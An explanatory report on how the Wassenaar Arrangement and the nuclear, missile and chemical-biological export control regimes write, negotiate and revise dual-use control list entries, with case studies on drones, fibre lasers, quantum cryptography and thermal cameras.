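# How multilateral dual-use control lists are revised and items decontrolled

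## What a dual-use control list contains and how an entry is written

A dual-use control list is a catalogue of civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses. A government that keeps one requires exporters to obtain a licence before they send anything on it abroad. Most of the entries now in force come from four informal groups of states, known as export control regimes, whose members negotiate a common text and then write it into their own laws. Many entries set a numerical threshold, such as a flight time or a computer's speed. These thresholds become outdated, because equipment that only an air force could buy in one decade may be on sale to hobbyists in the next. The regimes therefore keep revising their lists, adding some entries and narrowing or removing others. Officials call narrowing or removing an entry "decontrol".

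### How licensing uses the lists

The UK government's *UK strategic export control lists* (2013), a guidance page that officials still update, makes exporters responsible for checking the latest version of the list and getting a licence where necessary. If a product matches an entry, the company applies to the national authority for a licence. A licensing officer decides whether the product fits the wording, and then whether the sale to that buyer should go ahead. Customs officers compare the shipment with the licence at the border.

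So a listing is not a ban. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) points out that governments probably approve most applications. The system gives them the power to refuse when circumstances change.

Matching a product to a list entry is difficult because the two are described in different vocabularies. A manufacturer sells an "infrared camera", but the EU list has no entry under that name. It covers cameras built around a particular kind of heat-sensing chip that responds to wavelengths from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. People disagree about whether a given product fits an entry, and Evans traces many revisions to such disagreements. A company finds that an entry covers its harmless product, or an official finds that it misses a worrying one. Sometimes the problem is only wording. The Wassenaar list of military goods once covered parachutes for "rangers", an American term, and for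 "paratroopers", a British one. A 2009 rewrite replaced both terms with "parachutists".

### The four regimes

Each regime has its own subject and its own membership.

| Regime | Subject | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms, and dual-use items that contribute to them | 42 states |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and equipment, and nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 states |
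| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts | 35 states |
| Australia Group | Chemicals, organisms and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | 42 states and the EU |

None of the four regimes can bind its members. They work by consensus and rest on political commitment. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) states that export licensing decisions remain under national control. By general understanding, a state may add its own items to the common list but may not leave any out. National authorities usually merge the regimes' texts into a single list. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) draws on all four, and the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) has margin marks showing where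 an entry came from.

Revision matters more to ordinary commerce in Wassenaar than in the other regimes. States trade little or no weapons-of-mass-destruction technology, and few companies object to controls on it. But the Wassenaar lists also cover conventional dual-use technology, and Evans notes that their wording can take in a significant share of a country's exports. The 42 Participating States named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) are an awkward mix that includes the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India but not China.

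The Arrangement descends from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and a handful of allies set up in 1950 to keep strategic technology from the communist states. CoCom worked from the US embassy in Paris and never published its lists. A member that wanted to sell a controlled computer to China needed the committee's approval as well as its own government's, which no regime requires today. The end of the Soviet Union removed CoCom's justification, and many of its 17 members wanted to end American dominance over their exports. They dissolved it on 31 March 1994 at a meeting in Wassenaar, a town outside The Hague. They still wanted common lists, so they negotiated a successor with Russia and several other newcomers. Its founding text, the Initial Elements, dates from July 1996, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new body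 names no target states. Its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere, and it leaves every licence to the exporting government.

### The layout of the Wassenaar list

Wassenaar keeps two lists, a Munitions List for goods designed for military use and a much longer Dual-Use List. The edition posted as current on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page includes the changes members agreed in December 2025. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reports that this edition was published on 5 December, the day after the close of that year's Plenary, the yearly meeting that formally adopts changes.

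The Dual-Use List has nine numbered categories, but the fifth comes in two separate parts, which makes ten in practice:

- 1: special materials
- 2: materials processing
- 3: electronics
- 4: computers
- 5, Part 1: telecommunications
- 5, Part 2: information security, which mostly means encryption
- 6: sensors and lasers
- 7: navigation and avionics
- 8: marine
- 9: aerospace and propulsion

The categories on a control list differ greatly in length. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), sensors and lasers take up forty pages and computers take up six.

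Each category has the same five sections. Section A covers finished systems, equipment and components; B, the machines that test and produce them; C, materials; D, software; and E, technology, meaning the specific knowledge needed to develop, produce or use items in the other sections. For example, Section 1.A covers certain structures made of composite materials, and 1.B covers the winding and weaving machines that make them. Controls extend up the supply chain because a state that buys these machines no longer needs to import the structures.

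A few general notes apply to the whole list. The General Technology Note keeps listed know-how under control even when someone applies it to an unlisted product, but it exempts anything in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. A companion note exempts most software sold at retail to the general public.

The list ends with two shorter extracts from it, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. The Sensitive List repeats the entries that relate directly to advanced conventional military capabilities, and the Very Sensitive List is the subset of those that are essential to the most advanced capabilities. In the 2022 edition, the two fill about twelve of some 180 pages. Items on them need the same kind of licence as other listed items, but governments watch them more closely and report more about them to one another. An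 archived US government page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes a commitment to share as much information as possible about American exports of these items to countries outside the Arrangement.

### Reading one entry: drones

The Wassenaar entry for civilian drones is 9.A.12, which means category 9, section A, item 12. The US control list includes it as 9A012. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, printed the full US text in its rule *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026).

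The entry first names the item, non-military unmanned aerial vehicles and unmanned airships, and then adds a condition. The aircraft must be designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's direct natural vision, which excludes any meant to stay in sight.

Next come the parameters, of which there are two, maximum endurance and tolerance of wind. The thresholds combine them as follows:

- A drone that can stay up for an hour or more needs a licence whatever the wind.
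- A drone with an endurance of at least 30 minutes but less than an hour needs one only if its makers also designed it to take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more.
- A drone that cannot manage 30 minutes falls outside this part of the entry altogether.

A survey drone that can fly for 45 minutes and handle gusts of 40 km/h is not controlled. It becomes controlled if it is redesigned to handle gusts of 50 km/h, even if its camera and customers stay the same, or if a larger battery lets it fly for 60 minutes. The phrases that join the conditions ("any of the following", "all of the following") matter as much as the figures, and a revision that replaced one with the other could decontrol or control a whole class of products.

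Technical notes define terms and specify how to measure the parameters in an entry. Endurance, for example, is measured in a standard atmosphere, at sea level, in zero wind. Without that note, a manufacturer could quote whichever test flight suited it, and two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same aircraft. Another note defines 'natural vision' as unaided human sight, with or without glasses. Single quotation marks show that a term is defined where it is used, while double marks, as in "UAV", refer the reader to a definition at the back that applies throughout the list.

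The entry also covers kits for converting a manned aircraft into an unmanned one, and certain engines for flight above 15,240 metres. Two sub-items just before these are empty and marked "reserved". Wassenaar's own list has similar gaps, with labels such as "Not used since 2015". The remaining items keep their numbers when a control is removed, so that the national laws and company databases that refer to them do not all have to change.

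The last part of an entry is its exclusions, usually written as notes. Evans reports that the Participating States added a note excluding model aircraft from the drone entry because the Russian translation would otherwise have covered them. The EU's list did not include this note when Evans wrote, and the American text of 2026 doesn't either. The entry for composite structures has more exclusions, which cover semi-finished items designed for purely civilian use in sporting goods, cars, machine tools or medicine, and small patches for repairing civil aircraft. A regime can therefore decontrol a good deal by adding a note, without changing any threshold.

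One aircraft can also fall under two regimes. A drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more usually meets the endurance test in the drone entry, and it is also subject to missile controls. Missile controls also cover a drone with a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres, because it could spread chemical or biological agents. The US list gives these sprayer drones a separate number, 9A120. In both the EU and US lists, the first of the three digits shows which regime the control comes from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime, 2 for the nuclear regime and 3 for the Australia Group.

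### What qualifies an item for the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's test for inclusion is a short text called the Criteria for the Selection of Dual-Use Items, which is reprinted in its compendium. The founding states adopted the criteria in 1994, before the Arrangement formally existed, and the Plenary amended them in 2004 and 2005. The main requirement is that an item be a major or key element in a country's own development, production, use or improvement of military capabilities. Items that are merely useful to an army, such as boots and diesel, do not meet it.

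States should then weigh four further points:

- **Foreign availability.** Can buyers get a comparable item from states outside the Arrangement?
- **Ability to control.** Can governments effectively control exports of the item?
- **Clear and objective specification.** Can the drafters describe the item in such terms?
- **Other regimes.** Does another regime already control it? If so, Wassenaar should normally leave it alone, unless its own purposes call for additional coverage.

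The drone entry shows how the four points can conflict. Endurance and wind tolerance give a clear specification. The overlap with the missile regime is defensible, because that regime's 300-kilometre range threshold leaves out shorter-range aircraft that still matter in a conventional war. The entry is weakest on foreign availability, since the Bureau of Industry and Security itself finds that commercial drones that fly for less than an hour are widely available abroad. The criteria attach no weights to the four points and set no level of foreign supply at which an entry must be removed. States that want to keep a control and states that want to end it can therefore cite the same text, and they have to negotiate the outcome.

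### Why drafters prefer measurements to intentions

The third of those points, clear and objective specification, has become a drafting rule. Where possible, an entry should describe a product's measurable characteristics rather than what its maker or buyer intends to do with it. Evans describes the trend as a move towards "positive" lists, which use "objective criteria rather than broad, open-ended, subjective, or design intent-based criteria". The Munitions List still uses the older style, with broad headings such as "ground vehicles" and "electronic equipment" followed by the words "specially designed for military use".

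Entries use measurable properties mostly for practical reasons. An exporter can look up a drone's endurance on its data sheet, a customs laboratory can check it, and officials in 42 countries should get the same result. Intentions can't be measured this way. A measurable entry also limits the control to goods that someone has judged to be a concern.

Precise entries must be revised as technology changes. A broad entry such as "military electronics" rarely needs updating, because it covers new products automatically, but it produces many more license applications and leaves officers to argue over each one. Precision also makes lists longer. CoCom's lists grew partly because European members, who wanted to control only what contributed directly to Soviet military power, kept narrowing entries that Washington wanted to keep broad. And because the text is public, a very exact description of a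 sensitive component can come close to a blueprint.

In practice, drafters treat the rule as a preference. The drone entry gives figures but also depends twice on what the aircraft was "designed" to do. The first entry in the 2022 list covers seals and fuel bladders that are "specially designed" for aircraft or aerospace use and made of more than 50 per cent by weight of certain fluorinated materials. Drafters fall back on design purpose when no measurement separates the military article from the civilian one. Evans doubts that any entry is strictly objective, since each is a bargain among national experts who consider both security and export earnings. That seems right about where the numbers come from, but they are still useful because anyone can check a negotiated threshold, such as one hour, by measuring.

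### The two errors of a stale threshold

When technology moves past a threshold, the entry can end up requiring licences for harmless goods. The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reason for easing its drone controls in January 2026. It wrote that capabilities that once provided a military advantage had become widely available to consumers at much lower prices, and that export controls "have not kept pace". American makers had needed a licence to sell a drone in the 30-to-60-minute band to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The new rule lets them ship to most Wassenaar members without one. It changed only which destinations require a licence, because the thresholds belong to the common list. The bureau expects the whole rule, which also eases exports of some larger drones, to save about 30 applications a year, a small number that leaves out sales companies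 never pursued because of the paperwork.

A control list can also err by missing dangerous goods, either because the danger is new or because goods below a control threshold once thought safe turn out to be dangerous. Additions have been hard to agree in recent years. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the Wassenaar list, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted controls on such items on their own. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU's 2025 update covered risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimity. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's 2026 update added certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips.

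Governments hear about controls that are too strict more readily than about controls that are too loose. A company that loses an order to a foreign rival complains to its ministry and supplies figures. When a dangerous export needs no licence, there is no application or refusal to record, and the government may learn of it only when someone recovers the part from a weapon.

A single threshold can also be too strict and too loose at the same time. The drone entry requires licences for aircraft that can fly for 45 minutes, which buyers can get from many countries. Yet many of the small quadcopters that both armies in Ukraine have turned into weapons fly for less than 30 minutes, and the entry does not cover unmodified civilian models of that kind. Raising the 30-minute threshold would relieve exporters but exempt more drones that can be used as weapons, while lowering it would do the reverse.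 When endurance no longer distinguishes militarily important drones from others, changing the threshold cannot fix the entry, and the drafters have to find something else to measure.

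## How the Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists in a yearly cycle

Any Participating State can propose or block a change to the Wassenaar lists. States circulate proposals in late winter, technical delegations debate them from spring to autumn, and the Plenary adopts the agreed changes in December. The talks are held in private in Vienna, and the Arrangement publishes only the changes that every state accepted. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) describes the negotiations in detail, drawing on interviews with the negotiators. Most of the interviews date from 2006 to 2008, so some working practices may have changed since. Evans reused much of this doctoral research in the 2014 report on revising control lists.

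### Who starts a proposal

Only a government can submit a proposal, but the idea often comes from elsewhere. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies usually suggest additions, and companies usually suggest removals. Evans finds that amendments to existing entries are the most common kind of proposal and can come from almost anyone, including a licensing officer who sees that exporters keep misreading a phrase. A few proposals move an item from one list to another, for instance from the Munitions List to the Dual-Use List.

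Some governments have regular channels for collecting ideas for list changes. The US Commerce Department holds technical advisory meetings where companies, academics and campaign groups can make suggestions. In areas that states rarely revise, a proposal may start with a phone call to the responsible official.

The government then decides whether the idea is worth submitting that year. Officials check whether a similar proposal has failed before, and why, and consider how other countries' industries will react. The larger delegations also hold some proposals back, because meeting time is limited and a state that submits several contentious changes may get none of them. Additions are also hard to time. A control proposed too early restricts something that exists only in university laboratories, but if the state waits too long, researchers may have published the know-how, which exempts it from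 control. A former British official told Evans that timing was often the hardest decision.

### The thirteen-part form

The proposing state fills in a form with thirteen parts:

- **The change itself:** the submitting country, a title, the current text and the proposed text.
- **The argument:** the background and a technical justification.
- **The selection criteria:** one part for each criterion except clear and objective specification, which the proposed text itself is supposed to meet.
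- **Everything else:** consequential changes to other entries, a proposed review date, and other information.

A state that wants to add an item has to show that the item meets all the criteria, while a state that wants to remove one has to show only that it fails at least one of them. But the consensus rule makes removal harder than this lower burden suggests, because an existing control stays in force until every state agrees to lift it, however weak the case for keeping it has become.

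None of the thirteen parts covers civilian uses or the cost to exporters. Governments consult their companies about both, but Evans observes that delegates have to present such concerns as arguments about the criteria. For example, they can present a complaint about lost sales as evidence of foreign availability.

### One proposal in full: fibre lasers

Evans reprints a complete proposal dated 7 February 2007, with the country's name removed. It concerned fibre lasers, which generate their beam inside an optical fibre and can be small and efficient.

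The existing entry covered infrared lasers with wavelengths between 975 and 1,150 nanometres. A laser that produced a continuous beam of the cleanest type needed a licence if its output exceeded 150 watts, or 100 watts if it turned more than 12 per cent of the electricity it drew into light. The proposing state wanted to add a condition on bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the beam. The threshold for these more efficient lasers would fall from 100 watts to 5 if their bandwidth was 100 megahertz or less, and would otherwise stay the same. The state asked for the same split for certain pulsed lasers, measured by average power.

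Under the existing text, the maker of a 20-watt laser with an efficiency of 15 per cent could export it without a licence. Under the proposed text, the maker would need a licence if the laser's bandwidth were 50 megahertz, but not if it were 200 megahertz.

The state said that narrow-bandwidth fibre lasers suitable for efficient "frequency doubling" had come on the market in late 2006. Doubling the frequency of light halves its wavelength, so an invisible infrared beam of about 1,060 nanometres becomes a visible green one. The state argued that because the lasers were light and could run on batteries, a soldier could carry one as a weapon for dazzling people. It estimated the hazard distance for the naked eye at hundreds of metres to kilometres, and expected worse effects on anyone looking through a magnifying sight or night-vision device.

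The state made a good case on foreign availability. According to the proposal, only the United States made these lasers, so Wassenaar members could still restrict the supply. The rest of the proposal is weaker. Under controllability, the state wrote only that the lasers were so new that nobody knew how many existed, which does not show that governments could control their export. It gave no calculation for choosing 5 watts rather than 2 or 20, left the review date blank, and under "other information" gave the address of a manufacturer's product page. A form like this starts a negotiation among specialists, who can ask for the missing reasoning in person, but the published list will never include it.

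### The calendar

| Time of year | Step |
|---|---|
| Winter | Governments draft their proposals |
| Early March | They post them on the Arrangement's secure network |
| March–April | The Experts Group holds its first formal session, which ends with a poll of positions |
| June–July | Delegations meet informally and exchange new drafts |
| September | The Experts Group holds its second formal session and settles what it can |
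| Early December | The Plenary adopts the agreed changes |

Evans's 2014 report places the first formal session in March and April in one passage and in June in another. The thesis supports the earlier date. It puts the formal sessions in spring and September, and it quotes a Swedish official who described releasing a proposal in March, during the first Experts Group session of the year. The informal session takes place in June, so Evans probably confused the two sessions in the second passage, though the schedule may have shifted by 2014.

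### Inside the Experts Group

The Experts Group does most of the negotiating over the text. In the years Evans describes, it considered about 60 proposals a year, the great majority of them about the Dual-Use List. It met for roughly six weeks a year, so it considered about two proposals per working day.

Delegations differ in size. The United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more people, and Canada and Sweden one or two. Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent anyone. Delegates come from ministries of defence, trade or foreign affairs, and the mix of ministries affects the discussions. American defence officials estimated that only ten or twelve countries brought anyone from a defence ministry. The EU has no seat, so its officials attend in the delegation of the member state that holds the rotating presidency.

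Industry experts also attend, but only as members of a national delegation, and they usually stay just for the discussion of their own technology. They have to represent their government rather than their employer, but this rule has limited effect because a government is unlikely to bring a company's engineer to Vienna unless it and the company already want the same outcome.

The chair must manage all this in technical English, and some countries decline the job for that reason. Chairs customarily serve two years because they learn a good deal in the first. The custom seems to have survived; according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), the Netherlands took over the group for 2025, and the Arrangement kept it in the chair for 2026. A small permanent secretariat supports the delegations but has no vote. It compiles the history of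 each entry under discussion, including earlier changes and the reasons for them.

On a typical day the full group meets in the morning for questions and answers, then splits into technical working groups, each with its own chair and a few proposals to discuss. Many working groups have only a handful of members, but a contentious subject can draw thirty people. In the afternoon the full group reconvenes, hears reports and takes provisional decisions. The delegates work on the exact wording together. Until 2005 they took long breaks while someone typed and photocopied each new draft. That year the Arrangement installed screens in the middle of the oval table so that everyone could watch the text change.

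At the end of the first session, the chair polls the delegations. A state that isn't ready to accept a proposal can take one of three positions. A "favourable reserve" means it will probably accept the text as it stands. A "study reserve" means it needs more time. A plain "reserve" means it has a political or fundamental objection that it is unlikely to drop.

Governments spend the summer trying to remove these reserves through bilateral talks and informal meetings. If every state can accept the text by the end of the September session, the proposal has "conditional agreement" and goes to the Plenary. Otherwise the group drops it or carries it over to the next year. Under an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under consideration for only three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and rework it. A proposal submitted in March can therefore pass after about 9, 21 or 33 months. The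 rule removes proposals that have no chance of agreement, but it also gives opponents a reason to delay. Some states have kept a study reserve in place for years, and a state that did so for long enough could block a proposal until its time ran out without openly opposing it.

### The General Working Group and the Plenary

A separate body, the General Working Group, deals with policy. In Evans's account, it met for a few days each May and October, usually with more senior officials than the Experts Group. It writes guidance on how to apply the lists, such as a 2006 text on controlling know-how shared by email or word of mouth, but does not amend the lists themselves.

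The Plenary meets for two days, usually in the first week of December. The ambassadors and other senior officials must approve the budget, the policy documents and all the list changes. Most of them have attended none of the year's earlier meetings, so they have little chance to redraft technical entries, such as those on lasers. A state that cannot accept a change at this stage has to object before the whole Plenary and explain why, which turns a technical disagreement into a diplomatic one. Evans describes settling political problems before the Plenary as a major unspoken aim of the Experts Group.

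The Arrangement's own documents fit this description. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2012) describes its contents as "all agreed Experts Group amendments". University of Liège (2025) lists a summary of the 2025 changes dated the closing day of the Plenary, so the text must have been almost final before the ambassadors arrived. The next regular Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, under a South Korean chair.

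### An easy agreement: quantum cryptography

The need for consensus affects an entry's wording as well as its chances of adoption. In 2004 Britain proposed a control on quantum cryptography, which uses the physics of single particles to send a secret key in a way that lets the two parties detect an eavesdropper. The idea for the control came from the communications security branch of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

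Delegates debated whether the technology was cryptography, since it delivers a key but does not encrypt the message. They decided that the practical place to control it was the key system. Specialists, mostly from intelligence agencies, worked out the text in a separate room while the main group met. The full group usually accepts such texts without discussion, and this one met little resistance.

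The resulting entry was very broad. It named and defined quantum cryptography but set no threshold for distance or transmission rate. A former British official told Evans that the vagueness was probably deliberate, because the technology was young and the drafters did not want to give away too much. Industry had little reason to demand a narrower text, since existing notes already exempted banking and mass-market products.

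### A hard agreement: thermal cameras

Revising the controls on thermal cameras took three years and caused lasting resentment. Armies value these cameras for seeing in the dark. The cameras contain a grid of heat-sensitive elements called a focal plane array. A note written in 1991 exempted silicon arrays because the drafters assumed that silicon could not detect the relevant infrared light. Engineers later built heat detectors from a form of silicon, using ordinary chipmaking methods. Companies concluded that these detectors were exempt, although rival detectors that did the same job still needed licences.

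In 2002 France proposed deleting the note, but the American delegation blocked the change. "We killed it because we didn't understand it," an American source told Evans. The source thought the French proposal would have solved the problem. The next year Sweden proposed exempting cameras for civilian work such as firefighting and industrial maintenance. The Americans objected that a buyer could easily turn a firefighter's camera into a rifle sight, and Sweden withdrew the proposal to rework it.

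In 2004 the United States submitted its own proposal to close the silicon gap, and the group considered it alongside the revised Swedish one. No country disputed that the new detectors belonged on the list, but they disagreed about how broad the controls should be. Other delegations feared that the American text would cover car night-vision systems and ceiling sensors that count supermarket shoppers.

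The experts wanted a performance threshold but could not agree on one. They disagreed about how many elements an array could have before it mattered militarily, with suggestions ranging from 16 by 16 to 100 by 100. They also disagreed about how sensitive it could be, and even how to measure sensitivity. Meanwhile, American officials lobbied other countries' defence ministries directly, and several delegations felt that the Americans were going behind their backs. The deadlock ended when the Americans learned that British negotiators had permission to veto the whole change. The talks finished the night before the Plenary.

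The final compromise removed the silicon exemption, added a new control on the detectors and created a set of exemptions for finished cameras. The notes to the camera entry grew from 12 lines to 63. One note exempted cameras that produce no more than nine images a second. The US Defense Department was willing to release still cameras but not video cameras, because it did not want users to be able to follow someone throwing a grenade. It began at five images a second, while others wanted thirty, the normal video rate. An American official recalled that the US then moved to eight, another state held out, and they settled on nine. A consultant to British industry instead said that the threshold had to be higher than eight because British-made imagers ran at that rate. The consultant said the exemptions were "written effectively around our imager and counter".

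Both accounts may be right, since members can accept the same number for different reasons. Evans applies the term "incompletely theorised agreement" to bargains in which the parties accept the same text without agreeing on why. Such a bargain lets states with conflicting interests reach a decision, but it makes the threshold harder to maintain. If the members never agreed on what nine images a second was meant to prevent, they have no common test for when the figure is out of date.

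### How far the process is technical

Officials often call list revision technical work and reserve the word "political" for decisions about individual licences. This division helps keep most proposals out of diplomatic disputes and focuses discussion on things that delegates can measure. It failed in the camera dispute, where the outcome depended on a veto threat, a lobbying campaign and the product range of particular companies, even though much of the technical knowledge was not in question. "Politics came into the Expert Group," the former British official said, adding that it shouldn't happen but sometimes does.

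It is harder to judge how typical the dispute was. Evans calls it an extreme example of something that happens continually, and contrasts it with the quantum cryptography proposal, which was closer to the usual experience. The account of the veto also comes largely from the British side. It seems that most proposals pass or fail without a political fight, and that politics enters when a change threatens a valuable export market or a military advantage.

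States sometimes veto list changes for reasons unrelated to the technology. Evans reports that several states have at some point blocked every change in a given year to make a wider political point. This had already happened by 2014, before the Russian vetoes of recent years. Technical arguments cannot answer such objections, so governments consider the state of diplomatic relations before they submit proposals.

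### What a year's changes consist of

After each Plenary, the Wassenaar Arrangement publishes a table of what changed. *Summary of Changes* (2021) has 33 lines for the nine categories of the Dual-Use List. These lines fall roughly into the following types, although the table does not sort them this way.

| Type of change | Lines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 8 | Software for designing chips with an advanced type of transistor |
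| Amendments | 14 | Computer performance threshold raised from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops |
| Deletions | 2 | One item of materials-processing know-how |
| Editorial corrections | 9 | "Airfoils" respelled as "aerofoils" |

More than a quarter of the lines in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2018) correct spelling, punctuation or cross-references, including one that removes a surplus full stop. Such corrections are normal in a text that governments copy into law. Several of the 14 amendments are also small, such as replacing "used" with "designed".

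The eight lines of additions contain ten new entries, but not all of them extend the controls. Three are next to an existing entry whose frequency limit fell from 90 to 75 gigahertz in the same year, probably because the drafters split one frequency band into two. Some of the amendments, however, do extend the controls. One added gallium oxide and diamond to entries on semiconductor materials. Another deleted the words "films of" before "diamond", which appears to widen the control.

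Only four of the changes appear to loosen controls: the two deletions, the higher computer threshold, and an increase in the power limit for a class of lasers from 15 to 25 watts. One of the deletions may not have loosened controls, because the drafters added a cross-reference about gas turbine engines, which suggests that part of the subject remained controlled elsewhere. So in 2021 states extended the list more often than they cut it.

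One year is a small sample, and this one was unusual because the edition that the 2021 Plenary amended had served for both 2019 and 2020. The table may therefore contain two years' work. Dividing the 33 lines by the 60 proposals would not give a success rate, because the table omits failed proposals and a single proposal can alter several entries. The fibre-laser proposal, for example, would have changed five.

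The chairs' statements for more recent years describe the kinds of changes made but give no totals. In 2024 the Wassenaar Arrangement reported new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders for 3D printing, along with several clarifications, but no removals. In 2025 it reported that states had updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, and had removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. It mentioned no new controls that year. Both statements also refer to a continuing "comprehensive and systematic review" of the lists, without explaining how it works. Such a review could catch obsolete entries that no company has complained about and that no government has had another reason to propose removing.

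## How the nuclear, missile and chemical-biological regimes revise their lists

The three regimes covering weapons of mass destruction decide by consensus, as Wassenaar does, but they change their lists much less and seldom remove items. Evans found that most of them dealt with a few proposals in a normal year, compared with about 60 at Wassenaar, and that parts of their lists had gone decades without revision.

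### The nuclear lists and the review of 2010–2013

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. Its Trigger List covers equipment and material made specially for producing, processing or using fissile material for reactors and bombs. A supplier may send these items to a state without nuclear weapons only if all that state's nuclear activities are under international inspection. The Dual-Use List covers industrial goods that a weapons programme could also use, such as flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes and can make rotors for uranium centrifuges.

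By 2010 members had made few changes to the Trigger List since the 1970s or to the Dual-Use List since the 1990s, and they had made those one at a time, without a systematic review. In 2009 a working group on enrichment technology pointed out that some control parameters no longer mattered and suggested revising both lists. The 2010 Plenary, in Christchurch, launched a full review. Over the next three years technical delegates held nine official sessions of about a week each and continued their discussions in informal meetings and on a secure website.

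The group had no standard form for proposals, so the delegates wrote one. Unlike Wassenaar's form, it required a state to describe an item's non-nuclear uses and the effect of the change on non-nuclear trade. The state also had to support its rationale with outside scientific evidence. Evans lists the kinds of rationale states gave: new technology, loopholes enforcement officers had found, consistency with other regimes, intelligence that a country was seeking unlisted equipment, and experience with sanctions. Most of these are reasons to extend a control, and only new technology and consistency with other regimes could easily support removing one.

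States submitted about 120 proposals, mostly amendments, with some additions and only a few deletions. By the June 2013 Plenary in Prague they had approved 54, few of which were decontrols.

The delegates reasoned that the lists should remain "non-proliferation proof", and that licensing officers could take economic interests into account later. Suppose a company makes flow-forming machines and sells most of them to car wheel manufacturers. At Wassenaar, its government could cite lost sales as evidence of foreign availability and ask for the entry to be removed. The nuclear group, by its reasoning, would keep the entry and have a licensing officer approve the sale. Members made an exception only where the listing itself, rather than the control, burdened industry. Evans gives no example, but presumably the burden of listing is the work of checking products against an entry, and the burden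 of control is lost sales. Commercial concerns never prevented agreement on a proposal.

Participants told Evans that the review would now be continuous, though the 2013 Plenary's public statement did not mention this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What is the structure of the NSG?* states that the same Plenary created a Technical Experts Group to keep the lists complete and up to date. The group meets only when the Consultative Group, which handles policy between plenaries, refers a question to it. The regime therefore has a permanent body for revision but no fixed yearly cycle like Wassenaar's.

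The changes since have been small. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, reports that in 2022 members aligned the entry for flow-forming machines with the dimensions of the centrifuges they already controlled. The following year's chapter, by Brockmann and Héau under the same title, reports that members added three processes connected with heavy water, which some reactors need. They also narrowed the control on certain catalysts to those used for making heavy water or recovering tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. Members agreed on these changes even though they could not agree on a public statement that year.

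### The missile regime's procedure

The Missile Technology Control Regime has a single list, called the Annex, and no secretariat. The French foreign ministry distributes its papers, and the handbook MTCR (2017) describes monthly contact meetings in Paris. Members, called partners, share proposals through the ministry. Technical experts then discuss them during the autumn Plenary, or at an extra session if a partner offers to host one. Under rules the partners agreed in 2002 and 2003, an extra session can cover only business left over from the last Plenary and proposals submitted at least six weeks ahead. Evans counts between a few and a dozen proposals a year. When there are none, the experts discuss technology in general.

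After the discussion, the chair asks each partner for its position, which can be support, a study reserve or a reserve. The two kinds of reserve mean much the same as they do at Wassenaar. Proposals that every partner supports go to the Plenary for a formal decision.

In the missile regime, a sponsor cannot resubmit a proposal that fails to reach consensus after two years of discussion. Evans likens this rule to Wassenaar's three-year limit, which lets a sponsor rework the text, so the missile limit may be less strict in practice than it sounds.

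Recent changes to the MTCR list have been small. In 2022 the partners agreed on a few editorial corrections and clarifications. The *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), dated 14 March, marks a change to one item, in a section on materials. The date suggests that partners sometimes adopt a text without waiting for the autumn Plenary.

### The dispute over large drones

The Annex has two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Governments should apply a "strong presumption" of refusal to these exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only rarely. Category II includes drones that can fly as far but carry less, and many dual-use parts. Governments decide on these case by case.

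The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre figures date from the 1980s, when the regime's founders were trying to stop the spread of missiles for nuclear weapons. Large surveillance drones now exceed both. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that advances in drones had made this a poor benchmark.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that the United States presented a white paper at the 2017 Plenary and a formal proposal to the technical experts in March 2018. The proposal called for a maximum speed below which a Category I drone would receive Category II treatment. It included a method for measuring speed and a definition of "cruise missile", so that cruise missiles would stay in Category I. American officials revised the proposal repeatedly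 in response to other partners.

Although the regime had not agreed to the idea, the Trump administration announced on 24 July 2020 that it would treat selected Category I drones that could not fly faster than 800 km/h as Category II. On 12 January 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the policy into its rules for reviewing licence applications. A drone that carries 600 kilograms for 2,000 kilometres at 400 km/h still falls under Category I in the Annex, but American licensing officers no longer start from a presumption of refusal.

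The Biden administration kept the policy. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of manned fighter aircraft and decide all sales case by case. The Congressional Research Service mentions no speed limit in its account of the 2025 policy.

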